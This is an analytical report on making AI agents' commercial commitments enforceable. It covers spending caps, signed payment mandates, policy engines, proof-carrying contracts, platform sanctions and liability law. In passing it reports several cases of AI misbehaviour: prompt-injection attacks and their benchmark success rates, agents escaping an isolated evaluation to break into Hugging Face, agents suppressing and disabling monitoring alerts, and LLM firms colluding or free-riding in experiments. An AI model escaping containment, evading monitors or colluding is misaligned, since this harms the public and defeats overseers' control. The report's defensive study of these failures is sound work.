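A limit is harder to get around if whoever moves the money enforces it. A credential is a secret that gives access to something, such as a password or a card number, and a scoped credential works only for a particular purpose. The buyer's principal could give its agent a virtual card number that works only with this provider, for at most 100, until Friday. An attacker who takes over the agent could then spend no more than 100 on the card, and only with this provider. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) recommends this approach for companies, with the money kept in one place and a control layer that determines who may spend it, how much, with whom and for what.

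How much an agent can spend under a cap depends on how the cap is defined and enforced. A limit of 100 per payment still allows ten payments of 100. A limit on the total can also fail if the agent uses two payment companies and each applies the limit separately, so a budget of 2,000 allows spending of 4,000.

A spending cap also doesn't determine what the agent buys. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes. The open standard it describes, the Legal Context Protocol, records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and stops riskier purchases until a person approves them.

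Tighter limits also block legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps authorisation off the agent's own machine, tested a strict list of approved payees on a small set of banking tasks. Task completion fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Agents that trade with strangers routinely make such payments, so a list like this would block much of their trade.

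### Signed payment mandates

A card that works doesn't prove that its owner wanted this purchase. Payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and an agent that buys by itself breaks that assumption. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* deals with this through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and added purchases with no person present in version 0.2. The FIDO Alliance is developing it further together with a related framework from Mastercard. Applied to the dataset job, an unattended purchase goes like this:

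1. The buyer's principal approves a set of limits, such as one cleaned dataset for at most 100, on a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. This produces two signed "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The provider signs a checkout that states what it is selling and at what price.
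3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates tied to the fingerprint of that checkout.
4. The company that holds the principal's payment details compares the payment mandates with the limits and issues a credential for this purchase.
5. The provider checks the purchase mandates in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The agent receives signed receipts.

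Ordinary code has to make all these checks, because AP2 treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. Yet one safeguard oddly relies on the agent itself, which must not present the open mandates again unless it has received a rejection. The company that holds the payment details would be wise to keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured, because otherwise the agent might use one approval for 100 to buy several datasets.

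Mandates mainly help with proof. They make it hard for the buyer's principal to deny having approved the purchase, or for the provider to deny what it offered. In the deterrence condition (p − q)F ≥ g, better evidence raises p and lowers q, but something other than the mandate has to provide the forfeit F. AP2 doesn't cover how disputes are settled, and a mandate can't make the provider send a usable file.

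### What policy engines block and what they cost

Policy engines like Sapien apply more detailed rules than a spending cap. Researchers usually test them against prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions. In a stricter test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. The ranges below cover four models from Google and Anthropic.

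| | Short tasks (AgentDojo) | Long tasks (Toolathlon) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93–95% | 62.5–85% |
| Attacks ruled out by a simple list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 22.5–35% |
| Useful tasks lost with Sapien | 1–5 of 97 per model | 2 of 80 in total |

This worst case is the right one for judging a commitment, because a counterparty may be dealing with an agent that wants to breach and will look for any remaining gap. Ruling out 94% of attacks doesn't make a breach by such an agent 94% less likely. More than four fifths of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text, which fixed rules can't assess. Usually the agent put harmful content into a file or message it was allowed to write. In the dataset job, a rule can ensure that the provider's agent sends a file only to the buyer, but it can't easily check whether the rows in the file are clean.

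Most of the useful tasks that failed did so because a language model had written the policy without access to some of the data and got details wrong. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On the short tasks, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, and it failed 11 of the 20 tasks that had a refusal. It often had only one way to make the payment or send the email, so it repeated the same call or gave up.

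Other systems lose much more. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, compared five of them on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where the agent often has to find out from outside sources whom to pay or write to. Their own system, ActGov, uses a language model only to sort each call into fixed categories, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted email. Fixed rules then decide, and a solver has checked them for gaps and contradictions in advance. *Progent* (2025) is an earlier system that combines general rules with ones that a model writes for each task. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

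| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL and ACE stop nearly all attacks, but they also stop agents from doing their work. They fix much of the plan before the agent reads outside data, which doesn't work when the next step depends on that data. ActGov looks like the best compromise, and with the other three models it reduced AgentDyn task completion by at most 3.4 percentage points. But the comparison favours ActGov, because Zhang and colleagues refined its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with human review. When they used the AgentDojo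 rules on AgentDyn, only 10% of the tasks were completed. That is a problem for agents that trade with many strangers, because they will constantly meet unfamiliar tasks.

Hand-written rules can work well in a familiar setting. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on authority that one agent delegates to another, tested Progent and its own system on a set of AgentDojo tasks. Both systems blocked every attack. Under attack, each completed just under 60% of banking tasks and nearly 90% of office tasks.

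Another option is to train a model to act as the guard. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) built tests in which every violation used a permitted tool, so the guard had to check amounts, recipients and context. The best guard reduced the attack success rate by 40 to 44%. It is useful as an extra layer of protection, but more than half of the successful attacks remain, which is too many for a promise that somebody else relies on.

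### When a limit becomes a commitment

All of these systems protect principals from their own agents. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't judge whether the user's request is harmful. If the provider's principal tells its agent to sell the buyer's customer records, a policy written from that request will allow the sale.

For the buyer to rely on the limit, it has to be able to see it, and the provider's operator must be unable to lift it alone. Otherwise the statement "our agent can't send your records to anyone" is just more cheap talk. Where the limit is kept makes a large difference:

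| | Private setting | Limit held by a third party | Limit in attested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A rule in the provider's own harness | A company that stores the records and controls access to them | A program that holds the records and restricts their use |
| How the buyer can check it | It can't | By asking the third party | By remote attestation |
| Who can lift it | The operator, at any time | The third party | Nobody, unless the program allows changes |
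| Whom the buyer has to trust | The operator | The third party | The chip's maker, the program and anyone with physical access |

A third party helps only if it won't change the limit at one side's request. A bank will usually raise a card limit when its customer asks, so an ordinary card limit protects the customer but doesn't bind them. To make the limit binding, the bank would also have to require the counterparty's consent to any increase. With attested software, the buyer should check the rules that govern updates along with the rest of the program. The operator can still switch the machine off, which keeps the records from leaking but also stops the work.

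The limit also has to cover every route to what it protects. Restricting the agent does not protect the records if the provider's staff have a second copy, and a principal can always start another agent without restrictions. Locking up the records or the money is therefore safer than restricting one agent's behaviour.

Revealing a spending limit to the seller can weaken the buyer's bargaining position, as can revealing its agent's prompt. AP2 reduces this problem by showing each party only the limits it needs for its own checks, so the company that holds the payment details could check a price limit without the seller seeing it.

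### Proving that an action is allowed

Whoever writes a policy has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. For a self-driving car, it is easy to define a crash but very hard to list all the situations in which braking or steering would cause one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, gives most of this work to the agent. The parties write down the conditions that must remain true, and before each tool call the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps them true. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is difficult.

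A contract of this kind contains:

- clauses, which must hold at every moment;
- a goal, which defines when the work is complete;
- usually an escrow, which the provider receives once its agent has proved the goal;
- rules for ending the contract otherwise, such as a refund at a deadline.

The provider's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only connection to the outside world. The Airlock holds the escrow, works out what the agent must prove for each call, checks the proof and only then runs the call. A third party that both sides trust can operate it, or anyone can if both sides use remote attestation to check which program is running. Both sides can then see the limits, and neither can lift them alone. But an Airlock on a server that the provider controls would be exposed to the hardware attacks that let operators forge attestation reports.

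### The travel contract

The main example is an agreement between a family's agent and a travel agency's agent, which is to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget clause | At most 2,000 euros in commitments, including fees |
| Passport clause | The passport goes only to the designated consulate |
| Hotel clause | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
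| Expert | A model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Held by the Airlock | The passport and an escrow of 300 euros, separate from the budget |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights, and a granted visa |
| If the agent proves the goal | The agency receives the 300 euros without further approval |
| Otherwise | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa, or after 30 days |

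In the example session, the agency's agent pursues its own interests and first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating on record, so the agent can't prove the hotel clause, and the call doesn't run. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract keeps the expert's first verdict for a given hotel and set of evidence.

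Next it tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros, leaving 1,100. If the second night costs 600, the agent can prove that 900 + 600 is at most 2,000. If the third also cost 600, the agent would have to prove that 2,100 is at most 2,000, which is false, so it would have to find something cheaper. The contract sets no limit on any single booking, so the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

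Then an email arrives, apparently from the visa office, asking for the passport at a new address. The agent tries to send it but fails because the address isn't the approved consulate's. It also tries to collect its payment while the visa is still pending, and fails because the goal hasn't been met yet. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the goal has been met and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The Airlock only had to reject calls that came without a valid proof, so it didn't need to identify the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as a fraud.

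What the agent has to prove can be stated precisely. Write C(s) for "the clauses hold in situation s", and D(i, s, s′) for "a call with input i that starts in situation s may pass through situation s′". For every s in which the clauses hold and which fits what the agent can see, and for every s′, the agent must show that

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′).

The formula means that the clauses still hold in every state the call may lead to, including states in the middle of a call, such as when a payment is in progress. The agent must also show that the description D covers the call. Otherwise, a call that D left out would satisfy the formula automatically, because there would be no s′ to check.

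The world may change while the agent is writing its proof, so the Airlock rereads the situation at regular intervals. The proof has to cover anything that might change over an agreed number of intervals. After that, the proof expires and the agent has to start from a newer reading.

### Guarantees and assumptions

The first guarantee, commitment, is that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, even if an attacker has taken over the agent. They hold because the contract can start only when the clauses are true, and each later operation keeps them true throughout.

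The completion guarantee concerns how the contract ends. It can end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void, because the conditions for starting it didn't hold.
- It is settled, because the agent proved the goal.
- It is terminated, for example with a refund at the deadline.

If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. This doesn't guarantee that a bank will complete the transfer.

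A Lean version of the theory accompanies the paper, so a computer has checked the reasoning. The guarantees still depend on several assumptions about the world:

- **The checker is sound.** It accepts a proof only if the statement really follows.
- **The tool models are complete.** Suppose the agent proves that a booking brings the total to 1,980 euros, but the booking site adds a fee of 50 that the model leaves out. The proof is valid and the family has still spent 2,030.
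- **The records match the world.** A confirmation on file may not mean that the hotel is still holding the room.
- **The Airlock works as specified.** This includes the steps it takes by itself, such as ending the contract in time.
- **The agent is isolated.** It can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs.
- **The clauses say enough.** Keeping them must actually give the parties the protection they wanted.

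The theorem holds even if the appointed expert is wrong, because the contract treats the expert's recorded verdict as the truth. The family bears the risk that the expert gives a 7 to a bad hotel with flattering photos. Language-model judges are easy to mislead in this way, so the parties should test the expert on difficult cases before signing and restrict what evidence the agency can give it.

The design's main attraction is that none of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. The parties can examine the Airlock and the tools once and reuse that work for any agent. They can also agree on who is responsible for each assumption. For example, a payment company could be responsible for charges above the stated maximum.

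### What nobody has shown yet

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* contains theorems and examples but no measurements of use. It is unknown how often agents would find the necessary proofs before they expire, how much overhead the proofs would add, or how many useful tasks would fail for lack of a proof. Policy engines offer weaker guarantees, but researchers have at least measured their overhead.

Routine contracts will probably be manageable, because budgets and lists of approved recipients need only simple arithmetic and comparisons, and models can already write much harder Lean proofs, such as those in the work of Duclaux and colleagues on program equilibrium. For more ambitious clauses, no general method can decide the truth of every statement, so an honest agent may be unable to take a safe action because it can't prove that the action is allowed. The paper suggests ready-made modules for payments,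 bookings and other common operations, which would spread the cost over many contracts. Without them, writing a formal contract for one three-night trip could easily cost more than the 300 euros the agency earns.

The theory also covers only one agent under one contract. Its guarantees don't yet extend to several agents that share a budget or to an agency that hires a subcontractor.

### Idle agents, missing clauses and escapes

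An agent that does nothing never breaks a prohibition. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can persuade an agent to stop working without triggering Sapien. If the travel agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, every clause holds and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip. The agency's only reason to work is the chance to earn the 300 euros, which may not be enough if another customer offers more for the same time. A contract that blocks bad actions therefore still needs a price or a penalty that makes good work worthwhile.

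Written clauses can also miss what the parties meant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Its own travel contract has a similar gap, since no clause requires bookings to be refundable or the visa to be granted before hotels are booked. The agent could commit the whole 2,000 euros to non-refundable rooms, and if the consulate then refused the visa, the family would recover only the 300. The hotel clause also permits a hotel that pays a commission, as long as it has a rating of 7. The paper proposes that agents search for such cases before anyone signs, by describing a trip that satisfies every clause and asking whether the family would want it. That should catch many mistakes, but it will miss problems with trips that nobody thinks to describe.

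Finally, every guarantee in this section fails if the agent can act outside the system that checks it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A separate system should therefore enforce some limits. If an agent escapes from its Airlock, a bank that caps its card at 100 will still refuse a payment of 10,000, unless the agent breaks into the bank too.

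## Penalties imposed by operators and platforms

A permission system blocks only what its rules cover. It may stop the provider's agent in the dataset job from sending the buyer's records to a rival, but the agent can still deliver worthless data, deliver it late or not deliver at all. Either the platform where the two agents met or the operator that runs the provider's agent can respond to such breaches with a sanction, meaning a penalty after the fact. Neither has to hold the 100 in advance or foresee every way an agent might misbehave.

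### From complaint to appeal

A platform that penalises agents has to do five things:

1. **Detect.** A buyer complains, or a program finds something odd in the platform's records.
2. **Attribute.** The platform works out which agent was responsible and who runs it. A corrupted file may be the fault of the provider's agent, a subcontractor or the buyer's own software.
3. **Decide.** A person, program or panel compares the evidence with a published rule.
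4. **Penalise.** The platform takes money, customers or access away from the agent.
5. **Hear an appeal.** Somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it.

Appeals mainly protect honest agents. Suppose the platform penalises 80% of providers that breach (p = 0.8) and 5% of those that don't (q = 0.05). Appeals then reverse 80% of the wrongful penalties and 5% of the correct ones, so p falls to 0.76 and q to 0.01. The difference p − q is still 0.75, so a forfeit of 80 still deters a provider that gains 60 by not delivering. But the honest provider's expected loss falls from 4 to 0.80.

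Appeals need a limit, or guilty agents will appeal every decision. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. Under these rules, an arbiter judges whether a contested review was fair, not whether the disputed content is correct, and any case still in dispute then goes to a human.

### Penalties and a graduated scale

| Penalty | What the provider's agent loses | Main weakness |
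|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | An empty account can't pay |
| Lower ranking | Some customers, especially for valuable jobs | Works slowly |
| Rate limit | Any jobs beyond, say, two a day | The agent can still cheat twice a day |
| Loss of tools | For example, the ability to message new customers | May prevent honest work too |
| Suspension | All income for a fixed time | Leaves open jobs unfinished |
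| Exclusion | All future income on the platform | The operator can open a new account |

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest a "soft exclusion" in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a penalty milder than suspension but harsher than a lower ranking. The agent keeps working, but with fewer counterparties and under closer scrutiny.

Platforms can also start with a mild penalty and increase it for repeated breaches. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale in a simulated market, with fines as a share of a firm's profit in each round. The table applies a similar scale to the dataset job. The provider has already received the 100, fines are a share of that price, and suspension costs it five honest jobs at 40 each.

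| Step | Penalty in the experiment | Loss in the dataset job | Loss × 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 0 | 0 |
| First fine | 35% | 35 | 26 |
| Second fine | 75% | 75 | 56 |
| Third fine | 100% | 100 | 75 |
| Suspension | Five rounds without production | 200 | 150 |

Only the penalties at the last two steps exceed the 60 the provider gains by not delivering. The lower steps deter mainly by bringing the agent closer to the heavier penalties, which matters only if it plans to stay on the platform.

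Starting with low penalties helps because repeated findings are much better evidence than a single one. If errors are independent, the platform will find against an honest provider three times in a row in only 1 of 8,000 cases, compared with 51% of cases for a provider that always breaches. After three findings, it can impose a severe penalty with little risk of punishing an honest agent. Errors may not be independent, though. If a judge wrongly rejects an honest provider's work because of its file format, it will probably make the same mistake every time.

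### Whom a penalty deters

A fine influences a person's behaviour because the person remembers it and has less money afterwards. An AI agent may keep no memory between sessions and own nothing, so a penalty has to influence its behaviour in some other way.

A penalty can affect the model's reasoning during a task if the prompt describes it, as the warning about lost future contracts did in ContractSim. But a warning given in one task may not carry over to the next, so the platform has to include the agent's current standing in each new task or make it easy to look up. Johnson proposes a status page that agents and operators can query and would be responsible for checking.

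Penalties can also influence later training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation of pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. When the researchers penalized prices above the market average by reducing the algorithms' reward, collusion fell, approaching zero as the penalty grew. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training language models on records of sanctions in a similar way. But a platform's fines change a model only if its developer uses them in training, and the developer is often not the company that runs the agent.

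Fining the operator is usually the most dependable penalty. An operator remembers past fines, wants to avoid more, and can change an agent's prompt or replace its model. It may still overlook a small fine among thousands of transactions, so the notice should identify the agent and describe the breach.

### Limiting the damage

A sanction can limit losses even if it deters nobody. Suppose an agent takes 20 jobs a day, collects 100 for each and delivers nothing. If the platform needs a day to notice and suspend it, buyers lose 2,000. With a limit of two jobs a day for agents without a track record, they lose 200. This containment works whether the agent is dishonest, faulty or unaware of the rules. Unlike deterrence, it depends on how fast the platform acts rather than on how much the agent or its operator loses from a breach.

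Faulty agents need different treatment because a larger fine won't repair them. Johnson would put them in quarantine, where their work gets low priority and extra review but their errors don't count towards heavier penalties. Random errors suggest a fault, while patterned errors suggest intent. This distinction would matter in a real market, since planning failures caused many of the breaches in ContractSim. A dishonest operator could make its agent's breaches look random, so Johnson sets a time limit on quarantine, after which normal penalties apply.

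These rules still need testing. Johnson simulated other parts of the design with 100 agents, but the simulation never exercised the sanctions.

### When a new account costs 5

Exclusion is the heaviest penalty on the scale, but it may cost the agent very little. If a fresh account costs 5 and customers treat it like the old one, the most that the operator can lose is F = 5. The expected loss from breaching is then

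(0.8 − 0.05) × 5 = 3.75,

far below the gain of 60. The operator doesn't even have to wait for exclusion. On a graduated scale, it can breach once under each account, accept the warning and move on.

Changing the agent itself is almost as easy. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who receives a sanction on "Model A" and then releases "Model A.1", with a 1% change in its parameters. Nobody has settled how different a model must be to count as a new agent.

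One remedy is to make new accounts less valuable, for example by limiting a newcomer's first three jobs to small ones that pay 10 each instead of 40. Replacing an account then costs 5 + 3 × 30 = 95, which is more than the 80 needed for deterrence. Honest newcomers also lose 90 in income, but only once.

This works less well for AI agents than for people, because an operator can copy an agent. The copies can earn a good record on small jobs under spare accounts while the original keeps working at full pay. The spare accounts cost the operator almost nothing and may make a profit.

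Tying penalties to the operator is usually safer. Australia similarly penalized both companies and executives after two waste companies agreed to raise their prices. According to Idowu and colleagues, a court fined the companies 30 million and 3.5 million Australian dollars, and their former chief executives were banned from managing corporations for five years. The bans prevent the executives from starting again under a new company name. A platform that checks who runs each agent could likewise exclude all of an operator's accounts. If it can't check, it can ask for a deposit of 80, which the operator loses no matter how many accounts it has.

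### Punishment by other agents

Some groups of people keep order without a platform or a court because members punish each other. Economists study this with public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and the players divide it equally, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game for 15 rounds with seven copies of a model. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Contributions to a group's pot grew by 60%. Members of one group got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

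Punishment could make free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents are in that group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, but the other six can remove 18 of its tokens by spending one each.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
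| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

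The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They generally contributed less and free-rode more often, although o3-mini at medium effort never contributed 5 or less. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the newer models in *CoopEval* almost always defected with or without it.

The agents' choice of group is more informative about penalties. o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing was the most profitable choice there. A system of penalties can't discipline agents that are free to stay out of it. Because the agents chose their own groups, the experiment doesn't show whether sanctions made them contribute more.

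Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment. "Level-k" refers to how many steps a player reasons about what others will do. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In the version with punishment, players could then spend one token to remove three from another player. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024.

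| Final-round contribution | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered the models'. One reason may be that three of the six models tended to punish the players who contributed most. Players who received more punishment in one round didn't hand out more in the next, so this wasn't revenge. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

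The models also changed their behaviour much less than people did from round to round. In the games without punishment, people's contributions fell steadily, while the models' stayed level or rose. Punishment won't teach much to a player that doesn't adjust its behaviour in response to the previous round.

These findings may not apply to current agents, which are far more capable than any of the six models tested. The largest of the six did punish low contributors more, as a sensible enforcer would. The software also counted some unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than recorded.

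Even capable agents have a reason to leave punishment to others, because the punisher alone pays for something that benefits everyone. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, honest agents gained far less when agents had to pay to punish each other than when a regulator did it.

### Punishment by an authority

An authority whose job is to punish doesn't face this problem, and it can apply the same rule every time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such an authority in a market where two firms, each run by a language model, choose how much to make of two products. Prices fall as output rises, and the firms can keep them high at their customers' expense by dividing the market so that each makes mostly one product.

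The authority follows a governance graph, a published map of the standings a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. It works as follows:

1. Before the market opens, the authority publishes the graph, including every fine and time limit. It can't change them during the game.
2. In each round, a program examines the firms' public output for signs that they have divided the market. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
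3. If it finds such signs, a second program applies the penalty that the graph prescribes. It records each step in a log that allows additions but no changes.
4. Each firm's next prompt states its own standing, the other firm's standing and how to recover.
5. Two clean rounds earn a firm a credit, which it can use to move its fine down one step.

The researchers compared this with two other markets, one without rules and one where the prompt simply prohibited collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

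| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion for every model and every pair. The prohibition on collusion had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. In ContractSim, an instruction not to break the contract worked well. The prohibition on collusion may be harder to follow because two firms can gradually divide a market without agreeing to, whereas breaking a contract is a single clear act.

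The fines apply to a firm's whole profit, which helps to explain the result. If dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 100 to 120, a 35% fine takes 42, more than twice the extra 20. This fine deters collusion if the firm pays it in at least 48% of the rounds in which it colludes, assuming it is never fined by mistake. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state essentially the same condition but leave out mistaken fines.

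The authority acted in 81 of the 90 games, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It denied another 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough. In the games where it acted, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The penalties seem to have worked largely by correcting firms after they had started to collude.

The experiment probably overstates how well such an authority would work elsewhere. The authority penalised firms for the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could have made some of both products, avoided the fines and still kept total output low. Firms also couldn't change their names, leave the market or hide their output, and the authority had no stake in the outcome.

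### The operator's own interests

A platform earns money from the agents it is supposed to punish. Suppose it charges a 1% fee, and one provider completes 1,000 jobs a month at 100 each. Suspending that provider for a month costs the platform 1,000 in fees, while losing a cheated buyer who orders ten jobs a month costs it only 10. Ignoring complaints is therefore profitable until it drives away about a hundred such buyers. This gives the platform a reason to be more lenient with large providers than with small ones.

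A platform that kept the fines would earn money from every wrongful penalty, which would tempt it to impose them. Paying the fines to the buyer encourages false complaints. A reasonable compromise is to compensate the buyer for its actual loss and send the rest to someone with no part in the decision.

The operator of the provider's agent has an even stronger conflict of interest, since it may keep the 100 when its agent doesn't deliver. The operator's promise to discipline its own agents reassures a buyer only if someone else can penalise the operator.

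Publishing the rules and the log, as in a governance graph, makes favouritism easier to spot. A digital fingerprint of the rules proves that nobody has changed them since they were published. The platform could still leave complaints out of the log, so buyers also need a way to report breaches to an outside body.

### Who answers for an agent's contract

A court can order payment from money that isn't in the agent's account. An agent generally can't be sued, so the court must first decide which person or company is bound by the contract the agent made.

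The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* gives countries a template for legislation on who is responsible for an automated system's actions. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 for uses that include AI, smart contracts and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on who is responsible. If they haven't agreed, the person who uses the system to carry out those actions is responsible. In the dataset job, that is normally the provider's principal and not the company that trained the model.

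Under Article 7, a court only has to find out who was using the system, which avoids a difficult question about intent. UNCITRAL acknowledges in a draft guide that it may be hard to explain what an autonomous system did or to trace its actions to the will of a particular party.

Article 8 makes an exception for actions that one party could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew or should have known that it was unexpected. Suppose a forged price list leads the provider's agent to sell the dataset for 1 instead of 100. A buyer that knows the usual price probably can't insist on the deal, though it probably could if the price were 80. It is less clear what a buyer "should have known" if only its agent saw the price.

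A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, but companies can put similar terms in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted such terms with UNCITRAL, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

Suing over a single dataset would usually cost more than the 100 at stake, and a buyer can't sue someone it can't identify. Lawsuits are therefore most useful when the loss is large and the operator is known. A platform that verifies operators' identities makes its own penalties and the threat of a lawsuit more credible.

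### California's suit against OpenAI

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from practices the state considers risky.

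California argues that OpenAI tested its agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (lawsuit quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It does not argue that OpenAI told them to attack. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

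The case was still pending in early December 2026, so it doesn't yet establish what an operator owes to outsiders. If the state wins, operators would have more reason to restrain their agents, because they could lose far more than an account. But giving up profits alone would not be enough, because if the penalty F is only as large as the gain g, the condition (p − q)F ≥ g fails unless courts catch every breach and never make a mistake. Ordering the company to change its practices could increase the penalty and limit future damage.

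The suit may also affect how much operators disclose. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. If honest reports are mainly used as evidence against the companies that publish them, operators will have a reason to publish less, and p will fall. Courts and regulators could reduce that risk by imposing smaller penalties for failures that an operator reports promptly than for those it hides.

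## Binding commitments used for threats, bribes and collusion

A provider is easier to trust if it will lose a deposit when it fails to deliver. But a buyer can also put up a deposit that it loses if it pays more than 61 for the dataset, and then insist on that price. Leskelä notes that the ability to commit makes agreements more stable but also makes threats more feasible.

### A game of Chicken

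Suppose two agents can divide a gain of 6, and each can either insist on the larger share or give way. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other until one swerves.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

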